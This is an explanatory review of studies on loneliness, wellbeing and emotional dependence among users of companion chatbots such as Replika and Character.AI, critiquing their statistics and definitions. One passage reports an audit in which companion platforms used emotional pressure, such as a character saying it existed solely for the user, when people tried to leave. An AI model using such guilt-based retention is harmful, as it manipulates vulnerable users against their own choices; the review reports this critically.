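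The month-long group also got more pay, a daily routine and regular questions about how they felt. If these things are good for people, they should have helped the emotional group as much as the political one. If so, the emotional group's conversations may have done harm that cancelled the benefit, since the group did no better than people who had a single conversation. A group randomly assigned to have no conversations would help settle this. Fréget, Reshef and Senik included such a group in their French trial and found that daily personal conversations made people lonelier, although the control group had no daily task.

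### One extra case in 23

The researchers also fitted two straight lines for each person, one to their ratings of how engaging and likeable the AI was ("liking") and one to their weekly sadness ("wanting"). They described anyone whose liking fell while their wanting rose as having a dependency profile.

This profile was more common with the warm versions, with an odds ratio of 1.28. Kirk and colleagues convert this into a number needed to harm, a measure from medicine of how many people must be exposed to something for one more of them to suffer the harm:

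$$\text{number needed to harm} = \frac{1}{\text{risk with exposure} - \text{risk without it}}$$

If 21% of people with a cold version have the profile, the odds (those who have it divided by those who don't) are 0.21 ÷ 0.79, or about 0.266. Multiplying by 1.28 gives odds of 0.340 for people with a warm version. Risk is the odds divided by one plus the odds, so their risk is 0.340 ÷ 1.340, or 25.4%. That is 4.4 percentage points higher, so one more person would have the profile for about every 23 (1 ÷ 0.044) who get a warm chatbot instead of a cold one.

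The figure of 23 depends heavily on the starting risk. If only 5% of people using a cold chatbot had the profile, the same odds ratio would give one extra case in about 76 people. The figure therefore applies to this trial and this definition, and is a poor guide to how many of a chatbot's users will come to harm. On the illustrative figures, about five in six people with the profile in the warm group would have had it with a cold chatbot too.

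"Harm" is also a strong word for what the researchers counted. The profile is based only on whether liking and sadness rose or fell, and doesn't take wellbeing into account. Someone whose liking fell by one point while their sadness rose by one would qualify.

In the earlier version of the paper, only 23.4% of people had the dependency profile, in which wanting the AI rises while liking it falls. Liking and wanting both rose in 44.8% of people and both fell in 19.1%, while the other 12.7% liked the AI more but wanted it less. Overall, wanting rose in 68.2% of people and liking fell in 42.5%. If the two changes were unrelated, about 29% of people would have the profile (68.2% of 42.5%). The actual share was lower, so liking and wanting tended to move together, as they do for most pleasures.

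The comparison between warm and cold still holds, because coincidences should be about equally common in both groups. Warmth does seem to have led some people to fit the profile. But the trial can't show which ones, and four weekly answers about sadness, the last given at the final parting, are too few to diagnose anyone.

### Whether to call it dependency

A person can be sad that something has ended without being dependent on it. Viewers may be sorry when a series finishes even if they thought its last season was the weakest. The mild definition of emotional dependence requires only a felt need and distress at separation, and the trial found that warm chatbots had a small effect on the distress. Dependency in the sense that applies to drugs or gambling requires much more.

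Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The reviewers use the term "problematic use" only for people who lose control of a habit, let it crowd out the rest of their lives or carry on despite real harm. These problems could not easily have shown up in Kirk and colleagues' trial, because the researchers set the number of conversations, which kept participants from bingeing, and paid them to come back every day.

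Even "attachment" may be too strong a word. In the strict psychological sense that Dolan describes, people want to stay close to an attachment figure, turn to it in distress, gain confidence from it to explore the world, and suffer when separated from it. The trial measured distress at separation and, through its questions on reliance, something like turning to the AI for comfort. It did not measure whether the AI gave people confidence to do other things.

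The comparison with addiction also fits one of the two theories better than the other. Sadness at an ending resembles the distress in the opponent-process theory more than the wanting that Robinson and Berridge describe, which is an urge that reminders trigger and that can persist without distress. To look for that urge, researchers could record whether people think of the AI when their phone lights up, or how much they would pay for another conversation. The question about future companionship comes closer to measuring it, but the trial asked that question only before and after the month, so the answers can't show whether wanting grew week by week as liking declined.

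Clinicians have no agreed threshold for problematic chatbot use. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a 2026 review of research on problematic AI use, notes that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots and that researchers have borrowed their criteria from gambling, gaming and social media.

Evidence from much more deeply involved users points the other way. Another 2026 review, *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, describes how users on a Reddit forum reacted when Replika removed its erotic role-play feature. They reported grief, anger and loss, which the review compares to withdrawal. The most upset users were probably the most likely to post, so the posts are weak evidence of how common such reactions are. But they show that some people suffer badly when a company changes a chatbot they chose for themselves, and a trial of assigned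 ten-minute conversations would miss most of these people.

Kirk and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion than the name of the profile suggests. They acknowledge that a stronger dose of an addictive drug usually makes dependence worse, whereas the warmest chatbot put people off. They also found no outright harm to wellbeing, and think damage is more likely to come from heavy use that crowds out sleep, exercise or friends. Their trial could not test this because everyone's conversations with the assigned chatbot were short. A stricter test of dependency would let people keep the chatbot after the trial, without paying them, and record who goes on using it after they stop enjoying it and what they give up to do so.

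## Loneliness and human contact over a year of chatbot use

Researchers have followed people who used chatbots as much or as little as they liked for a year or more, to see whether heavy use reduces time with friends. These studies show fairly clearly that lonely people turn to chatbots for company. There is also some evidence that chatbot use then reduces time with other people, but the estimated harm to a typical user's wellbeing is small, and that estimate comes from data that can't show which change came first.

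### Comparing people with themselves

Suppose Anna is lonely all year and talks to a chatbot every night, while Ben is rarely lonely and never uses one. Any long-standing difference between them, such as shyness or poor health, could explain this pattern. A panel study with several surveys can avoid this problem by comparing Anna with herself. Researchers estimate her usual loneliness and chatbot use, then check whether she is lonelier than usual after months in which she used a chatbot more than usual. Lifelong shyness can't easily explain such a link, because it affects her answers in every survey.

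In simplified form, the calculation is

$$\ell_{i,t+1} = a\,\ell_{i,t} + b\,u_{i,t} + e_{i,t+1}$$

Here ℓ is how far person *i* is above or below their own usual loneliness in survey *t*, *u* is the same for chatbot use, and *e* is everything else. *a* measures how much of a lonely spell carries over to the next survey. *b* shows whether unusually heavy use comes before unusual loneliness, among people who started equally far from their usual loneliness. A second equation swaps loneliness and use to test whether loneliness comes before heavier use. This method requires at least three surveys, because two are too few to tell a person's usual level from a temporary change.

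Even three surveys may not be enough to separate lasting differences between people from changes within each person. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, the researchers surveyed students three times, but the model that separates the two did not converge, meaning the computer found no stable solution. They used a simpler model that mixes them. In that model, students who felt more supported by chatbots in the second survey were less lonely in the third. But students who felt more supported also tended to become more socially anxious, and anxious students tended to become lonelier. The chatbots may have made students anxious, or anxious students may have relied on chatbots all along.

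Comparing each person's answers over time still can't rule out the effects of events between surveys, such as a close friend moving abroad. Surveys several months apart also miss short-lived changes, such as a bad week that drives someone to a chatbot.

### Four surveys in four countries

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. Each time, they reported how often they had used chatbots socially over the past four months, which could mean regular conversation, companionship or advice on life decisions. In each survey, 26% to 30% said they had. The results therefore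 cover any amount of social use, and most participants were not heavy users.

Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways, with different results.

| Measure | Did feeling worse predict more social chatbot use later? | Did more social chatbot use predict feeling worse later? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation (one question) | Yes | Yes |
| Social connection (a broader measure) | Yes | No significant link |

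People who felt isolated or poorly connected tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. This selection effect appears on both measures in the table, so the evidence for it is more convincing than the evidence that chatbots then made things worse, which depends on the measure.

Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that social connection is a stable part of how people see themselves, while feelings of emotional isolation come and go. A few months of chatbot use might therefore affect only the feelings. This is plausible, but if people's social connection scores hardly change all year, researchers could easily miss a small effect, which makes the lack of a link with social connection less informative.

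The two results may not conflict. Although only one link was statistically significant, the two links may not differ significantly from each other. Researchers would have to compare the two estimates directly to show that chatbot use affects isolation more than connection.

Random error in the single question is unlikely to have produced the link with isolation, because such error usually obscures links rather than creating them. A bigger concern is that people may judge how isolated they are partly from their own behaviour. Someone who has confided in a chatbot for months may conclude that they are emotionally isolated, even if they see their friends as often as before.

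The abstract gives the direction of these links but not their size, and Dunn expects the changes to be "relatively subtle". In a panel this large, a statistically significant effect may still be too small to notice. With about 1,000 people, researchers will usually detect a correlation of 0.09, which would account for less than 1% of the variation in people's isolation.

Folk and Dunn also asked about major events such as moving house, breaking up, starting a steady relationship or becoming a parent. According to Hedrih, people did not use chatbots more after such events. A breakup was followed by lower social connection but not by more chatbot use. These events therefore probably don't explain the results, although a slower change, such as worsening depression, might not appear on a list of events.

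Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. They looked for patterns instead of testing a prediction made in advance. Researchers who do this can choose among many reasonable measures and models, and some will give a significant result by chance. The link between chatbot use and later isolation appeared on only one of two measures, so it especially needs to be replicated in a new sample.

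### Who looks for company on Character.AI

On Character.AI, people talk to characters that other users created, such as fictional heroes, romantic partners and therapists. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 US users once, and 237 of them also shared their chat histories. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2026.

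Only 11.8% of these users gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. But when they described the relationship in their own words, 51.0% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". In the shared histories, users sought emotional or social support in 80.3% of sessions. A survey that asks only for people's main reason will therefore miss much of the companionship.

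People with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were slightly more likely to use chatbots mainly for company. The likelihood was about three percentage points higher for people whose network was one standard deviation smaller. People with smaller networks also disclosed more about themselves to chatbots (β = −0.10 for network size), but they did not use chatbots more intensively overall.

People who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing than other users with the same intensity of use. The difference was 0.48, which appears to be about half a point on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers call their coefficients standardised, but the model's intercept of 4.57 suggests that they left wellbeing on its original scale.

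More intensive users reported higher wellbeing overall, but not if they used chatbots mainly for company. The table combines the coefficients to show the difference in predicted wellbeing, in points, from someone with average intensity or self-disclosure who used chatbots mainly for another reason.

| Main use | One standard deviation below average | Average | One standard deviation above average |
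|---|---|---|---|
| **By intensity of use** | | | |
| Something else | −0.30 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Companionship | −0.39 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| **By self-disclosure** | | | |
| Something else | −0.08 | 0 | +0.08 |
| Companionship | +0.02 | −0.28 | −0.58 |

In Zhang and colleagues' data, light and intensive users who mainly wanted company had about equally low wellbeing, while wellbeing rose with intensity of use among everyone else. The gap between the two groups was therefore wider among intensive users, which they describe as a stronger negative link between companionship and wellbeing.

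Lower wellbeing is more clearly linked to self-disclosure. Among people who wanted company, those who disclosed a lot scored about 0.6 points lower on wellbeing than those who disclosed little. Of the conversations with high self-disclosure, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18.0% suicidal thoughts. This suggests that people with serious problems have more to disclose, so their wellbeing would be lower even if talking to the chatbot helped.

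These patterns come from about 133 people who named companionship as their main use. Neither pattern was statistically significant when the researchers instead identified companionship use from users' own descriptions.

The researchers also tested whether a chatbot makes up for a lack of friends. If it did, having a small network would matter less for people who used chatbots for company. Among other users, a network one standard deviation smaller was associated with wellbeing 0.49 points lower. Given the margin of error, companionship use could offset at most 0.14 of those points, or less than a third. A chatbot might still make lonely evenings more bearable, but people with few friends who use one for company don't seem to be nearly as well off as people with more friends.

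In a separate survey of 404 regular users of companion chatbots, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. Neuroticism (a tendency to feel negative emotions), the size of people's social networks and problematic use were better predictors.

### Lonely people who report higher wellbeing

In a large study of Japanese adults by Nakagomi, Akutsu and colleagues (2026), people who used AI companions reported higher wellbeing, and the link was strongest among the loneliest (according to Liu, Shih and colleagues, 2026, in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*).

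This is what we would expect if companions helped lonely people most, but selection can also make chatbots look beneficial. Lonely people who try a companion may be more hopeful, or less depressed, than those who try nothing. A survey comparing these two groups would then find higher wellbeing among the users even if the companions had no effect.

Similarly, in the Character.AI survey, intensive use went with higher wellbeing mainly among people with small networks. Each standard deviation of intensity went with wellbeing that was 0.36 points higher for someone whose network was one standard deviation below average, but only 0.14 points higher for someone whose network was one standard deviation above average.

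People with small social networks who used chatbots intensely had slightly lower wellbeing than the average user, but higher wellbeing than people with equally small networks who used chatbots little. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) gives almost the opposite impression by linking intense use among people with small networks to poor wellbeing.

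The surveys still have conflicting results on companionship, which was associated with lower wellbeing on Character.AI and higher wellbeing in Japan. They covered different products and people and defined "use" differently, so the conflict doesn't necessarily reflect a difference between the two countries.

### Character.AI users a year later

Between August 2025 and May 2026, Zhang and colleagues resurveyed 439 Character.AI users, on average 12 months after their first survey. By then the positive link between intensive use and wellbeing had disappeared. People who were using chatbots intensively at the second survey had slightly lower wellbeing than others who had the same wellbeing score at the first survey.

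Part of the contrast may come from how people answer questionnaires. Most of the items on intensity and wellbeing ask how far people agree with a statement, so someone who tends to agree with everything will score high on both. Adjusting for people's wellbeing a year earlier removes only part of the effect of this habit and of other lasting differences between people, because two surveys were too few to estimate each person's usual level.

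People who used chatbots more intensively at the start disclosed more to them a year later (β = 0.28) and used them more for company (β = 0.32), after controlling for how they first used them. Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. Some people seem to start using chatbots for other reasons and turn to them for companionship later, so loneliness at the start can't fully explain companionship use.

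When the researchers compared people who had ended up with the same intensity of use, intensity at the start had no significant direct link with wellbeing a year later (β = −0.03, p = 0.51). Someone who had used chatbots heavily in 2024 and then stopped was not detectably worse off than someone who had never used them much. This is mildly reassuring about people who stop, although some may have stopped because their lives had improved.

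A second link, also −0.03, involved continued use. People who started as intensive users tended to remain so, and those who were still intensive users had lower wellbeing. The two links add up to −0.06, so a person whose use began one standard deviation more intensive than another's ended up about 0.06 standard deviations lower in wellbeing.

### How much of the link is displacement

To test displacement, Zhang and colleagues added the time people spent with others in person. At the second survey, one standard deviation more intensive use went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with others. One standard deviation more time with others went with 0.14 standard deviations higher wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives the part of the link that runs through human contact:

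$$-0.17 \times 0.14 = -0.0238 \approx -0.02$$

The displacement estimate of −0.02 standard deviations is a drop of about 0.03 points on the 7-point wellbeing scale, since the spread of the six answers implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Lowering one of the six answers by one step lowers a person's score by 0.17 points, so the estimate is equivalent to about one in five of these more intensive users giving one answer one step lower.

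The true figure could be further from zero. People estimated their time with others in broad bands, and such rough answers usually make the links between that time and other measures look weaker than they are. Even if this had halved the estimate, the corrected figure would be only about −0.05.

Taking both estimates at face value, lower in-person contact explains about 28% of the link between chatbot use and lower wellbeing, which doesn't support the abstract's claim that it mainly explains the link. After the researchers accounted for time with others, the remaining link between intensity of use and wellbeing was −0.06, more than twice the part that ran through contact. This remaining link was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), but that does not show that it is zero.

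The more basic problem is that displacement means a fall in contact, and the researchers measured contact only at the end. A man who works alone from home and has always seen few people would fit the pattern of heavy chatbot use, little company and low wellbeing, even if the chatbot had replaced no one. If the researchers had included the same question in the first survey, they could have checked whether people like him had seen others more often a year earlier.

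A survey that measures chatbot use, human contact and wellbeing at the same time also can't show which changed first. Low spirits can make people avoid their friends, and people who avoid their friends may then spend their evenings with a chatbot. The three scores would be related in much the same way if chatbot use had come first and reduced contact and wellbeing.

The researchers tried to address the timing by simulating how intensively people might have used chatbots between the surveys. They mixed each person's first and second usage scores in different proportions, added random noise and ran the analysis again. The link between use and wellbeing stayed negative, but it weakened as the first score received more weight. This could mean that only recent use matters, or that low wellbeing at the end of the year was driving use at that time. The simulated scores can't distinguish these explanations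 because they contain no new information about when people's habits changed.

Xiao (2026), in *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults*, took another approach and asked 843 people aged 18 to 29 whether a chatbot had replaced some of their contact with others. This question is about change, but an accurate answer requires people to know why they see their friends less.

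### The people who did not come back

Of the Character.AI participants, 37.1% answered the second survey, and heavier users and people with higher wellbeing were less likely to do so. The odds of returning were about 37% lower for each additional standard deviation in intensity of use and about 27% lower for each additional standard deviation in wellbeing.

The average scores are misleading because the first survey's averages cover all 1,182 people, while the second's cover only the 439 who returned, and happier people were less likely to return. Average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 to 4.41 and the sense of belonging from 4.50 to 3.82, but these averages could have fallen even if nobody's life had changed.

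Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction, which takes account of how likely each person was to return. They first estimated that likelihood from answers in the first survey and from how many earlier tasks each person had completed on Prolific, the recruitment website. They then gave each person who returned a score:

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\phi(z_i)}{\Phi(z_i)}$$

Φ(*z*) is the person's estimated probability of returning, and φ(*z*) is the height of the bell curve at *z*. Someone with an 80% chance of returning gets a score of 0.35, and someone with a 20% chance gets 1.40. The researchers included this score in their models of use, contact and wellbeing. If people who returned despite a low estimated probability differed from the rest in some unrecorded way, the score should account for part of that difference.

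The correction for dropout works best with a variable that affects whether people return but is otherwise unrelated to the results. The number of earlier tasks on Prolific is a reasonable candidate because it strongly predicted who came back. But people who complete many online surveys may also spend more time alone at home, which would link the variable to the human contact the researchers were trying to explain.

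The researchers counted the 108 people who had stopped using chatbots as having zero use. They got consistent results when they repeated the analysis without this group, so the findings don't depend on comparing people who quit with people who carried on.

### Replika users on Reddit

Public posts record people's lives before they take part in any study. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Reddit posts to compare Replika users before and after they first wrote about Replika. The paper was presented at CHI 2026, a conference on human–computer interaction.

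The researchers identified users by phrases such as "my Replika" and collected all their posts from the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. They estimated how likely each person was to be a Replika user from how often the person posted, which words they used and how often they already sounded lonely or depressed. The researchers compared people with similar estimates, which left 1,984 Replika users and three comparison groups.

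The next step was a difference-in-differences calculation, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change among Replika users. For example, if the share of posts that sound lonely rises from 2% to 3% among Replika users and from 2% to 2.4% in the comparison group, the result is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 points. The calculation removes lasting differences between the groups and changes that affect everyone on Reddit. The table shows the results in percentage points.

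| Comparison group | People | Extra rise in lonely posts | Extra rise in posts suggesting suicidal thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini forums | 5,849 | 0.58 | 1.39 |
| Users of voice assistant forums | 5,657 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Other Reddit users | 6,770 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

All six differences were statistically significant. The differences for loneliness amount to about one extra post in 200. The researchers also report these as relative differences of 63% to 106%, which sound far more alarming because such posts are rare.

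Replika users also wrote more about their relationships, and their language suggested more stress and depression than that of any comparison group. A general interest in AI probably doesn't explain these results, because they hold even when the comparison is with people who discuss ChatGPT and similar chatbots.

A more serious problem is that the method assumes that without Replika, its users' language would have changed in the same way as everyone else's. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that people the researchers interviewed had often turned to companions during loneliness, grief or relationship breakdown. Such people might have sounded lonelier over the following year anyway, and matching on earlier posts can't solve this if the trouble began just before they downloaded Replika.

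The date of someone's first forum post is also a poor guide to when they started using Replika. Some people may have used it happily for months and posted only when something went wrong, such as the removal of its erotic role-play feature. Their distress would then come from losing part of the companion rather than from using it.

Where people post may also affect the results. The researchers collected users' entire posting histories, which seem to include posts in the Replika forums. Loneliness is a common subject there, so someone who joins will write about it more often even if they feel no lonelier. The programs that detected lonely language were about 90% accurate in tests, but they classified only the wording of posts, which may not reflect how lonely the writer felt.

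The researchers interviewed 18 users of companion chatbots, whose accounts show how chatbots might displace human contact. One no longer saw the need for friends and said, "I feel like Replika is enough for me." Another had run out of things to say to a friend, so he practised on a chatbot character that resembled her. According to HIIT, the researchers don't think their findings settle whether relying on AI for emotional support is good or bad for people.

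### Whether chatbots replace people or lead back to them

Time spent practising on a chatbot can increase human contact. In another 2026 study by Dunn's group, described by the Association for Psychological Science, people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half used AI to prepare for it and half used AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation.

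Human contact was declining before ChatGPT existed. The Association for Psychological Science describes an analysis of more than 2,000 people who wore devices that recorded brief parts of their day. Between 2005 and 2019, the number of words people spoke per day fell by an average of 338 each year, a total drop of 28%. So if a survey finds that chatbot users see other people less than they did a few years ago, chatbots may explain little of the decline. To suggest that chatbots contributed, the survey would need to show that users' contact fell faster than that of similar people who don't use them.

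Trials that changed people's use give better evidence that chatbots displace human contact. People in the French trial ate more dinners alone after researchers asked them to have a daily personal conversation with AI, and ChatGPT users who gave up AI for two weeks met more people in person. But Guingrich and Graziano found no significant difference in social health between people who used Replika for three weeks and people who played word games. In the ChatGPT trial, heavier users socialised less after four weeks. Together, these results make some displacement likely, though not for everyone or every kind of use.

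Stanford HAI warns of a vicious circle in which loneliness leads to chatbot use and chatbot use leads to more loneliness. Whether loneliness would keep rising depends on the size of the two effects. Suppose a rise of one standard deviation in loneliness increases chatbot use by 0.2 standard deviations, and a rise of one standard deviation in use increases loneliness by the same amount. The first cycle then adds 0.04 standard deviations of loneliness (0.2 × 0.2), and the second adds only 0.0016. The initial rise in loneliness would level off at about 4% more than it would have been without the chatbot.

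In this simple version, loneliness would keep growing only if the product of the two effects were at least 1. The averages in these studies are far below that. A few people might still react much more strongly than average in both directions, for example by cancelling plans whenever they feel low and spending the evening with a companion chatbot instead. Identifying them would require surveying the same people often, perhaps weekly, because four surveys a year are too few to estimate how any one person reacts.

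## Whether emotional dependence on a chatbot is a harm

To show that emotional dependence on a chatbot is a harm, researchers need to find that dependent people are worse off in some other way, such as being lonelier or less able to run their lives. Needing someone and missing them when they are away doesn't usually mean that a person's life is going badly, and most happily married people would say they do both. Yet researchers often count dependence on a chatbot as a bad outcome in itself. Phang and colleagues, for example, made it part of their definition of emotional wellbeing.

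Dependence often goes with loneliness, but some very involved users aren't lonely, and nobody has shown that becoming dependent makes people lonelier. There is better evidence that people become distressed when a company changes or withdraws a chatbot they rely on.

### Dependent but not lonely

Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *Chatbot Companionship*, surveyed 404 adults who had used a companion chatbot at least once a week for a month or more, then grouped them using K-means clustering. This method treats each person's scores as a point in space and starts with a chosen number of centres, here seven. It assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

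Two of the seven groups had high scores for problematic use but differed sharply in loneliness.

| | Fulfilled dependent users | Lonely moderate users |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the sample | 18% (74 people) | 14% (55 people) |
| Problematic use | High | High |
| Loneliness | Below average | High |
| Length of sessions | Long | Average |
| Contact with family and friends | Average | Low |
| Reported effect of the chatbot on dealings with people | Talking to people is easier and more enjoyable, but less interesting | Talking to people is harder, rarer and less interesting |

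"Dependent" is a loose label here, because the researchers measured problematic use and feelings towards the chatbot, not emotional dependence itself. They describe the two groups as having similar patterns of use, although the fulfilled group, which was less lonely, had significantly longer sessions.

The fulfilled group was also more outgoing and agreeable than most, which may be why its members weren't lonely. It is hard to look for other reasons, because the paper lists identical percentages for the two groups' apps, conversation topics and motives, probably by mistake.

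K-means will divide any set of people into seven groups, whether or not seven kinds of people exist. One check is the silhouette score, which the researchers calculated:

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

Here *a* is a person's average distance from the other members of their own group, and *b* is their average distance from the members of the nearest other group. A score near 1 means that the person clearly belongs in the group the program assigned them to, and a score of 0 means that they would fit equally well in the nearest other group. The average was −0.04, so the groups overlap, and the typical person fits the nearest other group about as well as their own.

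We can also infer from the whole sample, without relying on these groups, that some people are dependent but not lonely. Problematic use and loneliness had a correlation of 0.36. If both follow a bell curve, about a third of the people in the top third for problematic use will be less lonely than average. People with high problematic use are more likely to be lonely, but their use is a poor way to tell whether a particular person is.

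### Close to a chatbot and less lonely

Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, grouped users by the kind of relationship they had with an AI. They reanalysed a survey of 467 British and American adults who talked to AI for social purposes, averaging 5.5 hours a week. Three quarters of the adults answered about a general-purpose chatbot. Sahandi and Banks based the groups on five measures: how useful the AI was, how enriching the conversations felt, how in tune with it people felt, whether they thought it could have feelings, and how far it had become part of who they were.

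The researchers settled on five profiles, ranging roughly from treating the AI as a tool to being deeply bonded with it. The most bonded 6.5%, about 30 people, were the least lonely, averaging 2.63 on a scale from 1 to 7. The 8.3% at the other end averaged 4.05. But most of the differences between profiles were too small to distinguish from chance, and the profiles accounted for only 4% of the variation in loneliness.

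The profiles accounted for 34% of the variation in how much the AI gave people a sense of closeness and care. Sahandi and Banks conclude that AI can meet a need for closeness within the relationship without ending a person's wider disconnection from others. This fits the trials in which a chat relieved loneliness only briefly. However, some of the contrast comes from the questionnaires. The profiles were defined partly by how in tune people felt with the AI, so it isn't surprising that they predict feeling close through it.

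Even the users with the strongest bonds were, on average, unsure whether their AI could feel anything, so these bonds don't seem to depend on mistaking a chatbot for a conscious being. Closeness also isn't the same as dependence, and the survey measured how strong the bond was but not whether people could do without it.

Neither of these surveys followed anyone over time. The fulfilled users in Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes's survey may have been sociable before they used a chatbot, or the chatbot may have given them confidence. They could also be at an earlier stage than the lonely users, if people lose their friends only after a few years of problematic use. Fewer than 8% of the people in that survey had used their chatbot for more than a year or so.

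Both surveys also recruited current users, so they missed anyone who had quit because a chatbot made them miserable or because it had helped them enough that they no longer needed it.

### Using a chatbot often and needing it

People can use a chatbot every day without depending on it. Chen, Yang and Chang (2026), in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, measured frequency and dependence separately. They surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China, of whom 168 used AI for company, for reassurance or to share their feelings.

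These 168 people were less lonely than the others. The difference was about 1.2 points on a scale from 3 to 9, for people with an average number of friends and relatives to turn to and similar health, income, education and living arrangements. It was larger among people with fewer human contacts.

Among the users, however, those who were more dependent on AI were lonelier. The researchers measured dependence with four statements, such as "I find it difficult to stop or limit my conversations with AI", which people rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each extra point of dependence went with 0.75 points more loneliness (margin of error 0.49 to 1.01), after adjusting for how often people used the AI and how many human contacts they had. Frequency of use had no clear link with loneliness once the researchers adjusted for dependence. Each step up in frequency went with 0.22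 points less loneliness (margin of error 0.52 less to 0.08 more).

Dependence was associated with loneliness, and frequency of use didn't explain the association. In the survey by Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, problematic use also predicted loneliness, but session length did not. A company trying to find its struggling users would probably learn more by asking whether they can stop than by measuring how long they spend chatting.

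Even so, most of the dependent users in Guangzhou were not lonelier than people who didn't use AI for company. The average user scored 2.69 for dependence and was 1.2 points less lonely than a similar non-user. Each extra point of dependence went with 0.75 points more loneliness, so a user would have to score about 4.25 for dependence to be as lonely as a similar non-user. If scores follow a bell curve with the reported spread, only about 4% of users would score that high. This estimate is rough because the 1.2 and 0.75 figures come from separate models, but it shows how dependence can go with loneliness among users while users as a group are less lonely than non-users.

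The survey was done only once, so it can't separate selection from displacement. Its questions may also create part of the link. One of the four statements is about relying on AI to calm down when upset, and people who are rarely upset have little reason to agree with it. The researchers didn't measure depression or anxiety, so their dependence score may partly measure how often people feel bad.

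### Attachment, addiction or neither

Psychologists disagree about what to call a strong bond with a chatbot, and the name affects whether it sounds like a problem. De Freitas calls it attachment, the bond that children have with their parents and adults with their partners. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe much of the same behaviour, but they call some cases addiction and look for six signs that the psychologist Mark Griffiths identified in other compulsive habits.

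| What the person does | Marker of attachment | Sign of addiction |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the chatbot close at hand and in mind | Proximity maintenance | Salience |
| Turns to it when upset | Safe haven | Mood modification |
| Is distressed when it is unavailable | Separation distress | Withdrawal |
| Feels more confident elsewhere because of it | Secure base | None |
| Needs more of it for the same effect | None | Tolerance |
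| Tries to cut down and fails | None | Relapse |
| Neglects other parts of life for it | None | Conflict |

People may keep a chatbot close, turn to it for comfort and miss it whether they have a healthy attachment or an addiction, so these signs alone can't establish which they have or whether it harms them. A healthy attachment should also make people more confident in the rest of their lives, while an addiction should make them neglect the rest of their lives and fail when they try to cut down.

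De Freitas argues that people already treat AI companions as they treat other attachment figures. In one study he cites, Replika users talked to the app every day, and some kept it open while they worked. In another, users felt closer to their Replika than to anyone except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users put it below every human relationship. If these are attachments, missing the companion or seeking comfort from it is not unhealthy, since a psychologist would worry more about a person with no such bonds.

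He accepts that the evidence for a secure base is the most tentative. It includes a survey in which 18% of American teenagers said they used AI companions to practise social interactions, but the survey does not show whether the practice works.

De Freitas thinks some bonds with chatbots are unhealthy. An unreliable attachment figure can make people anxious and clingy, and a companion that changes with each update is unreliable. He also describes an audit of five companion platforms, all of which used emotional pressure when people tried to leave. One character told the user that it existed solely for them. Such messages appeal to the urge to care for someone in distress, so a user who leaves has to give up a source of comfort and also abandon a companion that seems to need them.

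Shen and colleagues argue that chatbot use can be addictive, based on 334 Reddit posts and comments in which people described their own use. Their best evidence is that some of these people tried to stop and went back, or that chatbot use interfered with the rest of their lives. Attachment alone doesn't explain why someone would repeatedly fail to quit something they want to quit. The researchers attribute the appeal to what they call the "AI Genie", the ability to get exactly what you want with almost no effort.

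Researchers have described three types of chatbot addiction: to role-play as an escape, to a chatbot as a companion, and to asking one question after another. Only the companion type is clearly about a relationship. A man who stays up until four asking ChatGPT about Roman history may have lost control of his use without feeling anything for the chatbot, so addiction and attachment can occur separately.

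The researchers searched forums about AI for posts close in meaning to the word "addiction", then read the results and kept the relevant ones. People who describe themselves as addicted will report signs of addiction. The posts are therefore good evidence that some people have these problems, which critics of the idea had doubted, but they don't show how common the problems are.

The research may not yet justify either label, addiction or attachment. Shen and colleagues report that critics of the idea of chatbot addiction see too little evidence that users suffer bad consequences or struggle to function. Posts by people who already call themselves addicted address only part of that objection. The case for attachment is also incomplete, because there is so little evidence that chatbots work as a secure base. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) describes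 two common faults in questionnaires on AI dependence. Some may confuse emotional dependence with relying on a chatbot to get things done. Others ask about strong feelings for the chatbot but not about signs of dependence.

Some measures define attachment as a symptom. *Frictionless Love* (2026) used a language model to look for six signs of addiction in Reddit posts, including "Dependency (Attachment to Chatbot)" and a short-term change in mood. A post by someone who was fond of a chatbot and felt better after talking to it could therefore show two signs of addiction without mentioning any harm.

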